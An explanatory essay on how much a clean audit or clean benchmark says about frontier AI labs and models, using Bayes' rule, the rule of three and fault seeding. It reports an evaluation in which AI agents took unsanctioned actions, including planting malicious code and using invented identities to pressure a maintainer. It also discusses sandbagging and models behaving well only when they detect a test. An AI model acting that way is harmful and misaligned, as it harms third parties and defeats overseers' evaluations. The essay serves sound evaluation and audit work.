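# What a Clean Audit Shows: Rating AI Systems and Labs When Nothing Was Found

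## Clean results and favourable ratings

An audit checks an organisation's work against a standard or against the organisation's own claims. A finding is an auditor's record of a specific fault, violation or weakness, and an audit, inspection or test that ends with no findings has a clean result. An adequacy rating is a judgement that an area of safety work is good enough. Inferring an adequacy rating from a clean result can be a mistake, because auditors may find nothing at a well-run organisation, but also at one whose work they could not examine or one where nothing happened all year.

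In artificial intelligence, the problem mainly concerns the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI, and the outside bodies that have begun to examine them.

### What auditors, inspectors and evaluators examine

People in the field use the word "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outsiders should examine frontier developers, defines it and related terms more precisely. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI model, a system or the organisation that runs it, such as giving a model a set of hacking tasks and scoring the results. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can have assurance that the stated information is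 accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. Evaluations may supply part of an audit's evidence. An inspection is a direct look at a site, its equipment and its staff, often by a public authority. Short-notice inspections of facilities belong only to the most demanding kind of audit in the proposal, which Brundage and colleagues consider infeasible at present.

Much of what is called AI auditing does not meet these definitions. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews the literature on audits of AI components combined into a larger system. It sets three conditions for an audit: independent auditors, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and an examination of the whole system. Over half of the documents reviewed did not specify an auditor role, and their criteria varied widely. The review concludes that these audits look more like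 evaluations, though over 66% of them were still concepts or proposals, so the sample reflects a young research field more than commercial practice. When an audit finds nothing, the missing standard is the serious gap, because if nobody settled beforehand what would count as a fault, "no findings" may mean only that the testers saw nothing they thought worth writing down.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort what auditors can examine inside an AI company into three levels. At the model level, auditors check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect the model's real behaviour and whether its filters withstand attempts to defeat them. The system level covers the access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response around a deployed model, as well as the security of its weights, the numbers produced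 by training that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. The governance level covers internal decision-making, including board oversight, safety committees and the checks a model must pass before release. Brundage and colleagues add computing hardware, because an auditor who does not know how much computing power a company has and how the company uses it cannot tell whether any training run went undisclosed.

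Evaluations suit the model and parts of the deployed system. An inspector can check a data centre's locks and who holds the keys. Learning how a company decides on a release requires an audit, in which someone reads its records and interviews its staff. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks consisted mostly of model evaluations and security certificates, with little evidence that they extended to company-wide governance. A lab could therefore hold several clean results without any outsider having looked at how it makes decisions.

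### Four statements that readers run together

Brundage and colleagues give an example of what a brief outside audit might conclude. After three weeks of testing through the company's programming interface, the auditors "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." Suppose the company had promised not to release any system with that ability. A hurried reader could take the sentence to mean that the auditors found no violation, that no violation exists, that the company's safety work is adequate, or that the system is safe.

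The statement that the auditors found no violation describes three weeks of their work. It is true as long as they looked and recorded no violation, even if they examined very little.

A clean audit supports the claim that a company has no violations only to the extent that the audit would have found one. This depends on the detection probability, the chance that an audit would find a given fault if the fault were there. Detection probability depends in turn on coverage, the share of the relevant systems, records, period or activities that the auditors examined. An auditor with excellent tests who examines one system in ten may have a high chance of catching a fault in that system but has almost no chance of catching one in the other nine.

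Adequacy depends on a standard of what is good enough, which may be higher than anything the rules require. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law as one that lets companies design their own risk management practices and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. Under such a law, a company that writes itself an undemanding plan and follows it perfectly will have no violations, but may still have poor safety work. Conversely, a lab that files a report two days late has broken a rule, but its safety work may be excellent.

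Whether the system is safe depends on what it does in the world. Competent safety work can leave a hazard that nobody in the industry yet knows how to detect. Brundage and colleagues write that some uncertainties would remain even after years of access to everything a company does, including unknown weaknesses in the best current alignment techniques (methods for making AI systems act as people intend). A system can also be harmless only because it is too weak to do damage, and then the safety team deserves no particular credit.

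Financial auditors have long faced this confusion, which they call the "expectations gap." The public believes an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, but the auditors' mandate is more modest.

The gap matters in practice in late 2026 because audits of AI developers are moving from voluntary to required, and people will read the results as grades. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, participation in outside assessment was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. Since then, Illinois has passed a law requiring annual independent audits of the largest developers from 2028, with a published summary of the findings, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). California does not require audits, but under its new rules an audit can help a company limit its legal liability, as Mondaq's *California Establishes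 First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains. In December the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Brundage and colleagues expect audit credentials to count in government procurement and insurers to offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. Underwriters need a yes, a no or a number to quote a premium, and they will derive one from the audit report even if the auditors didn't intend to provide it.

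### Why an audit comes back clean

Sometimes an audit finds no fault because there is none. For example, a lab may have a policy against releasing any model that has not passed a fixed set of capability tests. The auditors rerun the tests, read the records for one release, and confirm that the staff followed the policy. The clean result is correct because of what the company did.

A fault can also lie outside the audit's scope. Frontier developers run many systems, including research models, previews for business partners, versions adapted for single customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for auditing only the most visible or best-behaved of these. Auditors might establish that a company's main chatbot has good controls but never examine an internal coding agent with access to the company's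 servers. Their report would be accurate about the chatbot but would mislead anyone who read it as an assessment of the whole company.

An audit also covers only the system as it was when tested. If the company loosens a filter or connects the chatbot to a new tool a week after the auditors leave, the underlying model is the same, but the configuration they tested is no longer in use. The auditors could not have found a fault that the change introduced.

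Auditors can also miss faults that are inside the audit's scope. A model may have a dangerous ability that appears only after skilled elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do, for instance by giving it better tools or many more attempts. Testers can run industry-standard tests on the right model for three weeks and never see the ability. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If that is right, missed faults should become a more common cause of clean results.

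Concealment is different because someone is working against the auditor. A company might train an extra model and leave it out of the documents it hands over. In a brief audit, the auditors accept the company's statements largely without checking them, so they would have no reason to look for the model. AI also adds a problem that accounting does not have. A model may perform below its real ability when tested, which researchers call sandbagging, and this can happen without anyone at the company knowing.

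Concealment can also happen after an audit. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), an account of AI assessments in the Global South, describes two audits. A funder chose to publish one. The institution that commissioned the other was free to decide whether to release it and suppressed it, although it was the more alarming of the two. A member of the public who searched for its findings would have found none. Two audits cannot establish how often this happens, but they do show that a lack of published findings is weaker evidence than an audit that found nothing.

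Finally, a clean result may reflect low activity, meaning that staff did little of the work or rarely used the control being audited, so there was little or nothing to observe. Suppose a lab requires two executives to sign any exception to its release policy, and nobody asked for an exception in the year under audit. The auditor would find no violations because the rule never applied.

### Thin inspection and low activity

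An outside reader cannot tell whether a clean report came from an empty exceptions file or a hasty audit. The two need different remedies, as the example of two imaginary labs shows.

One lab had 200 security incidents during the year, and its auditor read the files on four of them and found nothing wrong. This is thin inspection, because the auditor has seen only 2% of the available evidence. With another month, the auditor might read sixty files in total, and a clean result would then carry much more weight. The other lab had no incidents, so an extra month there would leave its auditor with the same empty log.

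Readers cannot tell from a coverage figure that a lab had no incidents to examine. Its auditor can truthfully report having examined every incident of the year, even though that means zero out of zero.

Inspection is often thin partly because auditors' time costs money. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an audit can support. They estimate (very roughly, by their own account) that an audit at the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level $1 million or more. The more expensive audit involves months of work instead of weeks, and deeper access. More time alone doesn't help an auditor who faces a scope limitation, a restriction on access, time or records that keeps the auditor from gathering the evidence needed. If the first lab refuses to release the other 196 files, for example, another month won't help unless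 the lab relents.

Extra work at the quiet lab has some value. An empty incident log may mean that no incidents occurred or that the lab's monitoring missed them, and an auditor with time to search the raw system logs can sometimes tell which. If the search turns up an incident that nobody handled, the year was not quiet and the auditor has a finding. If it turns up nothing, the auditor has better grounds for calling the year quiet but still does not know how the team would cope with a real emergency. Staging a drill would give the auditor something to watch, but only by creating activity, and staff may perform differently in a drill they expect than in an emergency at three in the morning.

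### Four default rules

A rating scheme needs a default rule for scoring areas where the evidence is missing. The rule can assign a favourable score, a middling one, an unfavourable one, or none. If a scheme assigns no score and publishes that fact, it has issued a withheld rating, whether or not it gives a reason. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, used an "N" for this purpose in its ratings of power plants.

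A hypothetical rating scheme scores labs from 1 (poor) to 5 (good) in five areas of safety work. It judges incident response by how the team handled real incidents. One lab's incident-response team has a written plan and a rota but had no incidents all year. The lab earned a 4 in each of the other four areas.

| Default rule | Team's score | Reasoning | Lab's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 5 | Nobody recorded a fault | 4.2 |
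| Middling | 3 | There is no evidence either way | 3.8 |
| Unfavourable | 1 | The team has not shown that it can do the job | 3.4 |
| None | Not rated | There was no performance to judge | 4.0 |

The lab's average ranges from 3.4 to 4.2 on the same evidence, depending on the default rule, so a buyer comparing two labs rated under different schemes might be comparing only the default rules. Each rule also has a drawback. A favourable default rewards a lab for failing to notice its incidents, while an unfavourable one penalises a lab that had few incidents because it was good at preventing them. A default of 3 looks the same as a 3 that another team earned by handling a dozen incidents neither well nor badly.

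Withholding the team's score is cautious in its own row of the table, but not in the average. Dividing by four areas instead of the usual five gives the same result as awarding the team a 4, the mean of the other four scores. A reader who sees only the average has therefore, in effect, received a rating for incident response.

The choice of default also depends on why the evidence is missing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, which amounts to an unfavourable default for refusals. This is sensible when a company has something to hide, because it removes the benefit of hiding it. But a score of 1 would treat a team that opened all its files and had no incidents to record as though it had refused access.

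## Probability theory: how much a clean result should change belief

To work out how much a clean result counts in a lab's favour, a rater needs to estimate the chance that the lab had a serious fault before anyone looked and the chance that the audit would have caught it. Both estimates are usually guesses. But a rater who accepts the clean result without guessing still assumes that the auditors could not have missed anything.

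### Bayes' rule for one audit

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose a rater thinks, before an audit, that there is a 30% chance that a lab has a serious fault. Suppose also that the auditors never raise false alarms, so a sound lab always gets a clean result. If p is the prior chance of a fault and d is the detection probability, the chance of a fault after a clean result is

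p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The arithmetic is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary labs, of which 300 have the fault and 700 do not.

| Detection probability | Faulty labs with a clean result | Sound labs with a clean result | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 700 | 30 / 730 = 4.1% |
| 0.2 | 240 | 700 | 240 / 940 = 25.5% |
| 0 | 300 | 700 | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |

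The bottom row describes the auditor with the empty exceptions file. This auditor had no chance of catching executives willing to approve a bad exception, so he or she should be as worried about them as before the audit.

Before the audit, the odds of a fault are 300 to 700. A clean result from the best audit in the table cuts them by 90%, to 30 to 700, and a clean result from the weaker one cuts them by 20%, to 240 to 700. As long as there are no false alarms, a clean result cuts the odds of a fault by the detection probability. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the fault exists, divided by its probability if the fault does not exist. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio, 0.1 for the best audit and 0.8 for the weaker one, gives the new odds.

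A low final figure can also come from a low prior alone. If a rater starts with a 5% suspicion, a clean result from the weak audit leaves 4.0%, almost the same as the strong audit left for the lab that started at 30%. But the rater has learned very little from the weak audit and a great deal from the strong one. Raters therefore need to justify their priors separately, for instance from the average record of comparable labs.

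An audit can have a different chance of detecting each fault. For the lab whose auditor read 4 of its 200 incident files, we assume that the auditor picked them at random and would recognise a mistake on sight. If staff mishandled one incident, the auditor had a 2% chance of catching it, so the clean result lowers a 30% suspicion only to 29.6%. If staff mishandled 20 incidents, the auditor had about a 35% chance of catching at least one, and the same 30% suspicion falls to 22%. An auditor who read sixty files would almost certainly catch at least one of the 20 but would still have only a 30% chance of catching a single mistake. A clean report from that larger audit could justify a good mark for routine work and no mark at all on rare lapses.

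### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

This seems to contradict a well-known saying in medical statistics. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) warned doctors against calling a clinical trial "negative" when it had merely failed to show a statistically significant difference between treatments. In one of their examples, researchers comparing two treatments for internal bleeding enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested they needed 1,800. The trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result even if the treatments differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile, yet they concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

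By the usual convention, about 5% of trials give a significant result when there is no difference. The trial was therefore about 95% likely to find nothing whether or not the treatments differed. Finding nothing had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should not have changed anyone's mind.

The saying fits that trial, but it is false as a general rule, as a short proof in an essay on the website Read the Sequences shows. If finding a piece of evidence would raise the probability of a hypothesis, then failing to find it must lower that probability, because the original probability is a weighted average of the probabilities after each outcome. The drop may be tiny if the evidence was unlikely to turn up anyway. A more defensible version of the saying is that absence of evidence is often only weak evidence of absence, which is compatible with Bayes' rule and with everything in Altman and Bland's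 article. They recommend that anyone told "there is no evidence that A causes B" first ask whether there is any information at all. Readers told that an audit found "no evidence" of dangerous abilities could ask the same question.

Altman and Bland also show why counting clean results is a poor way to combine them. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a significant benefit, but when researchers pooled the data, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Counting trials would have given a score of 19 to 5 against a treatment that worked. A rater who counts clean audits could make a similar mistake if each auditor saw something odd but too slight to record as a finding. If auditors kept notes on these observations, a later auditor could pool them.

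For single trials, Altman and Bland recommend reporting the range of effects that the data cannot rule out. In a follow-up letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), they criticised a study for concluding that removing children's adenoids was ineffective against ear infections when its results were compatible with an 18-percentage-point reduction in risk. Testers who have seen no failures can also calculate such a range.

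### The rule of three

Many AI tests repeat a similar trial hundreds of times, for example by sending a model one harmful request after another. The useful question is then how often the model fails. If p is the chance of failure in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean series becomes. To get an upper bound, testers look for the failure rate at which a clean series would happen only 5% of the time:

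(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. Thus 300 clean trials put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", a 1983 paper by the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand, presented this "rule of three."

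*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) brought the rule to surgeons' attention when they were reporting series of keyhole operations with no serious complications. In the series Eypasch selected, no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. A bound of 12% corresponds to about 25 operations, which is far too few to call a technique safe.

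Eypasch points out that a high upper bound from a small series of operations shows only that the surgeons have less data, not that the operation is more dangerous. This is a problem for a rating scheme that scores labs on their upper bounds. A lab that ran 30 clean tests would get a bound of 10% and a lab that ran 3,000 would get 0.1%, even if their models were identical. The scheme would in effect apply an unfavourable default to the lab with less testing. That may be a reasonable policy if the lab chose to test so little, but it doesn't measure how safe the lab's model is.

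*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) also objects, on Bayesian grounds, to using the bound as a cautious estimate. The paper argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that analysts should put everything they know into the prior and carry the whole range of uncertainty through to the decision. Priors meant to express ignorance can produce different estimates. After 300 clean trials, for example, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 300, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about 1 in 600.

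Combining upper bounds is also misleading because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes, their pessimism compounds. Suppose harm occurs only if two independent safeguards both fail, and each has passed 300 clean trials. Multiplying the two upper bounds gives about 1 in 10,000, while multiplying the expected failure rates under the first of those priors gives about 1 in 91,000. An insurer who used the bounds as estimates would charge for roughly nine times the expected risk, and the excess would grow with each added safeguard.

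### 122 runs of a hacking test

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported an unusually well-documented case of rare bad behaviour. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which AI agents, models that work through many steps on their own, attempted a hacking challenge 122 times. The evaluators had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it.

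Ten runs in 122 is a rate of 8.2%. If that were the true rate and the runs were independent, an evaluation of 10 runs would have about a 42% chance (0.918¹⁰) of missing the behaviour entirely. Evaluators would need 36 runs to bring the chance of a clean result below 5%. If the institute had stopped after ten runs, it could easily have reported nothing unusual, even though it considered the behaviour serious enough to shut down all the related tests.

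The combined rate hides large differences between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (3%). At those rates, ten runs would all come back clean about 10% of the time for Mythos 5 and 75% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The other five models had no recorded unsanctioned actions in the remaining 44 runs, an average of about nine runs each. Nine clean runs give a 95% upper bound of 28%, which is higher than the rate for Mythos 5, the worst model in the test. The data therefore do not show that any particular one of the five behaved better than Mythos 5, although together they make it unlikely that all five were as bad.

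These calculations assume the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left accounts and files on GitHub, a code-sharing website, with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the unsanctioned actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. It also reports that in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. The rate could have been much lower with different prompts or a fresh environment for each run, so 8.2% is the rate for that evaluation and should not be treated as a fixed property of the models.

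An audit can also come back clean because nobody noticed a bad action. AISI's security team discovered the incident when its general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no live monitoring specific to this evaluation. If reviewers noticed only half of the runs with unsanctioned actions, they would need 72 runs instead of 36 to have a 95% chance of noticing at least one. AISI is now rechecking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, which is the right response for anyone whose earlier clean results depended on weaker monitoring.

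### What a clean benchmark is worth

Developers commonly test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of requests, and report how often its answers were harmful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July, calculates how much evidence a clean benchmark provides. Red-teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model gives harmful answers at some worrying rate p, and that it does so at half that rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean result on n prompts is then

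[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely cited benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the worrying rate is 1%, the likelihood ratio is (0.99 / 0.995)⁵²⁰, or 0.073, so a clean result divides the odds of the worrying rate by about 14. Kaur expresses this as 3.8 bits, where each bit is a factor of two. If the worrying rate is 0.01%, the likelihood ratio is 0.97, or 0.04 bits. The table gives Kaur's figures and shows how a clean result would change a 30% suspicion that the model has the worrying rate.

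| Worrying rate | Chance that such a model passes all 520 prompts | Evidence from a clean result | A 30% suspicion falls to | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 3.8 bits | 3.0% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.38 bits | 24.8% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.04 bits | 29.5% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.004 bits | 29.9% | 460,514 |

A clean result is weaker evidence when misbehavior is rare, because better and worse models both usually pass. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 prompts will answer 520 prompts without misbehaving 95% of the time, and one that misbehaves half as often will do so 97% of the time.

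Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a given testing budget. A clean result is the most reassuring result a benchmark can give, so it sets the ceiling on reassurance. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a benchmark cannot even halve the odds of a worrying rate below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for such rare harms developers should stop building bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

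How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the two hypotheses equally likely. The odds that the model is unsafe must then fall a hundredfold before release is the better choice. By Kaur's formula, this takes 915 clean prompts if the worrying rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is 0.01%. A rater could set the threshold for a favourable score in the same way, requiring more evidence in areas where a mistake would do more damage.

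Kaur also finds that a clean result can outweigh an observed harm. Suppose the worrying rate is 0.2%, so a bad model would produce an average of about one harmful answer in 520 prompts, and a better model an average of about half that. One observed harm is then only slightly more probable if the model is bad, and gives 0.25 bits of evidence that it is. Observing no harms gives 0.75 bits of evidence that the model is the better one. The two observations carry equal weight when the worrying rate is about 0.13%. At lower rates the observed harm is stronger evidence, and at 0.01% it carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result.

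The paper's headline example uses a rate of 1%, at which a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harm. But at that rate the bad model should have produced about five harmful answers, so seeing only one also favours the better model, as Kaur acknowledges in discussing the formula. For a benchmark of this size, the rate must be in a fairly narrow range, between about 0.13% and 0.27%, for one harm to point towards the bad model and still be outweighed by a clean result.

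When the question is whether a model can produce a harmful output at all, a failure is much stronger evidence than a clean result. If testers can reproduce a dangerous output by a procedure with a 1% false positive rate, the odds that the model is capable of it rise a hundredfold. A clean benchmark result barely lowers those odds, since a capable model that seldom shows the ability would usually pass too. A rater judging dangerous abilities should therefore not let a long clean record cancel one confirmed failure.

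Kaur's formulas also cover skilled human attackers, for whom the number of prompts matters less than how well the attack separates bad models from acceptable ones. In an invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign provides 3.2 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match that at a worrying rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns provide only 2.9 bits. An attacker's record of breaking nearly every model is therefore little help in interpreting a failure. To measure the success rate against bad models, testers need a model known to have the fault, much as in experiments with planted faults.

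The calculations assume that prompts are approximately independent, that the testers use one fixed scoring rule, and that the acceptable rate is half the worrying one. The harm rates are also assumptions, and Kaur says that published estimates are sparse. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security firm that may gain if developers buy more skilled testing. Still, anyone can check the simple mathematics by hand. The assumed harm rates deserve more scrutiny because the verdict on any benchmark depends on them.

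### What breaks the formulas

Benchmark prompts often come in families written from the same template, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within it. With families of 25 and a mild correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300 clean prompts count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly where it matters.

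Developers do not always publish enough data for readers to make this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a 2023 model, for which evaluators sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. The report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled, so readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is what users experience.

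The formulas also assume that the tests resemble the situations in which the system will operate. If a model gave dangerous medical advice only in Welsh, a million clean prompts in English would put no bound on the harm to Welsh speakers. When Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came only from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still resemble what real attackers send, as their designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

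How much test recognition weakens a clean result depends on whether the model recognises individual prompts or the whole set-up. If a faulty model recognises four test prompts in five, at random, and behaves well on those, testers can compensate by sending five times as many. But if there is a 50% chance that a faulty model would recognise the whole set-up and behave well throughout, it has at least a 50% chance of passing, however many prompts the testers send. A clean result could then never cut the odds of a fault by more than half, so a 30% probability of a fault could not drop below 17.6%. Kaur uses information theory to make the same point, that when a single decision by the model shapes all its answers, those answers together cannot carry more information about its safety than that decision does.

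Calibration alone does not solve this problem. Testers might plant a fault in a reference model, find it 90% of the time, and use 0.9 as the detection probability for the model under audit. That figure is too high if the audited model recognises tests and the reference model does not. Believing it is in a test can also make an agent behave worse, because an agent that mistakes the real internet for a training ground may do things there that it would otherwise avoid. AISI could not establish how far its agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

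Repeated audits have a similar limit when they share a blind spot. Suppose five audits come back clean, each with a detection probability of 0.5. If their chances of missing a serious fault are independent, all five will miss it one time in 32, and a 30% suspicion falls to 1.3%. But if they all use the same method, which always catches half of serious faults and never catches the other half, the suspicion falls to 17.6% after the first audit and stays there. Before raising a lab's score for a run of clean years, a rater should check whether the auditors changed their methods. A single audit by a different method could provide more evidence than several repeats.

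Finally, a clean result becomes weaker evidence as the system changes. Suppose a clean audit with a detection probability of 0.9 has lowered the chance of a serious fault to 4.1%, and updates have a 2% chance each month of introducing a new one. If nobody finds or repairs anything, the chance of a fault rises to about 15% after six months and about 25% after a year, which is roughly the chance immediately after a clean result from the weak audit, with its detection probability of 0.2. The 2% is invented, and the real figure will vary between labs, but frequent updates can cancel most of the benefit of a good audit within a year.

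Judgements about risk go out of date in the same way. AISI had decided that earlier generations of models could have open internet access during tests, and it concedes that it did not revisit this decision quickly enough as the models became more capable. The decision could have been sound when it was made and still become a bad one. A favourable rating should therefore include the date of the audit and the version of the system examined, and should lapse after a major change.

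### Very low failure rates

Engineers of safety-critical software met these limits decades before AI developers did. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that their earlier work on the subject began with requirements that certain such systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take 342 years, and changing the software during that time would cast doubt on the results.

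*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) observed that requirements for ultra-high dependability are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. Showing that a system is reliable enough is often a bigger problem than building it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but accepts that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

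The problem remains when we use Bayes' rule. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, a period without failure gives only an even chance of getting through another period of the same length, so a hundred clean days justify even odds on the next hundred. Confidence about the next hundred years must come from something else, such as knowledge of how the system works. Engineers can also build in redundant parts and multiply their failure rates together, but they have to show that the parts do not fail together, and testing for a rare joint failure takes just as long as testing the whole system.

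Recent research on language models tries to learn more from each test than whether the model passed or failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses elicitation probabilities, the chance that a given query draws out the unwanted behaviour. A model may pass an ordinary test on two queries even though one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing harm and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. If testers can estimate these probabilities, they can measure how the highest ones grow as the set of queries gets larger, and extrapolate to the number of queries a deployed model will receive. The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

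*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same formula as the rule of three. Instead of observed failures, it counts queries whose probability of harm is above a threshold, so testers can learn something from a test in which no harm occurred. If 99.9% of queries are below the threshold, the chance that 1,000 new queries include at least one above it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. To check the method, the researchers took 309 queries with 25 paraphrases of each, 7,725 in all, and used 30% of them to predict the risk in the other 70%. They report that the predictions were reliable at different thresholds of harmfulness.

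This is encouraging, but the task was easier than forecasting for a real deployment. Both sets came from the same collection of queries, and the second was only a little over twice the size of the first. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* describes extrapolation to billions of queries as feasible because it means extending the trend only slightly further. The paper also lists needed improvements, including checks on whether the test set captures the extreme cases and estimates of how uncertain each forecast is. It expresses the hope that past queries will be representative of future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggests that developers build their test sets from previous usage or small trial releases. Past usage is a poor guide to an attacker who has not yet tried anything, so for deliberate misuse the forecasts would need to be combined with tests in which skilled people search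 for the worst queries.

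## Experiments with planted faults: how often auditors miss them

Bayes' rule needs a detection probability, and so far the examples have used guesses. Researchers can measure it by planting a fault that only they know about and asking auditors to look for it. If they repeat this with many faults or auditors, the share found estimates the detection probability. They can also read the reports of auditors who missed the fault. In an ordinary audit, nobody can identify those reports because nobody knows which faults were there.

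### The fault-seeding calculation

Software engineers call this fault seeding. Someone adds n errors to a program that already contains an unknown number of real errors, N. Testers then find r errors in total, of which k are planted. The classic version, explained in GeeksforGeeks' *Mills' Error Seeding Model*, assumes that testers are equally likely to find a planted error and a real one. They should then find about the same share of each, which gives

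N ≈ n(r − k) / k

If testers find 8 of 10 planted errors and 4 real ones, the estimated total number of real errors is about 10 × 4/8 = 5, so one probably remains.

If testers find 8 of 10 planted errors and no real ones, the estimate is zero real errors, but the program may still have some. Suppose it has one. The testers have then missed three of the 11 errors, and under the model's assumption, the real error has a 3 in 11 chance of being among those three. The same reasoning works for larger numbers.

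| Real errors in the program | Chance that all 8 errors found are planted ones |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 3.5% |

At the usual 5% threshold, this result rules out three real errors but not one or two. Someone who initially thought there was a 30% chance of a single serious error should still think the chance is about 10%.

The formula would also give zero if the testers had found only 2 of the 10 planted errors and no real ones. But they would then have had a 9 in 11 chance of missing a single real error, and the 30% suspicion would fall only to 26%. Readers can tell these two cases apart if the audit report gives the number of planted errors found as well as the number of real ones.

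Where planting faults is impractical, two testers can search independently. If the second finds 8 of the 10 errors that the first found, the second tester's detection probability is about 0.8. This method could suit an audit of a lab's board minutes, because nobody should forge minutes for an experiment. The estimate is too high if both testers overlook the same kinds of error.

### Why planted faults differ from real ones

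The calculation fails if planted faults are easier or harder to find than real ones. In software they tend to be easier. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) compared the two using fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs to other software until something breaks, and the fuzzers typically found planted bugs significantly faster. The tools that plant bugs put them on paths through the program that known inputs already reach, and fuzzers reach the nearby code easily too. If the tools chose locations arbitrarily instead, the bugs might be impossible to trigger.

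Researchers usually plant a fault in an AI model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic changes a small part of the model's internal workings. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, warn that this may make planted behaviour easier to find than behaviour that emerges more diffusely.

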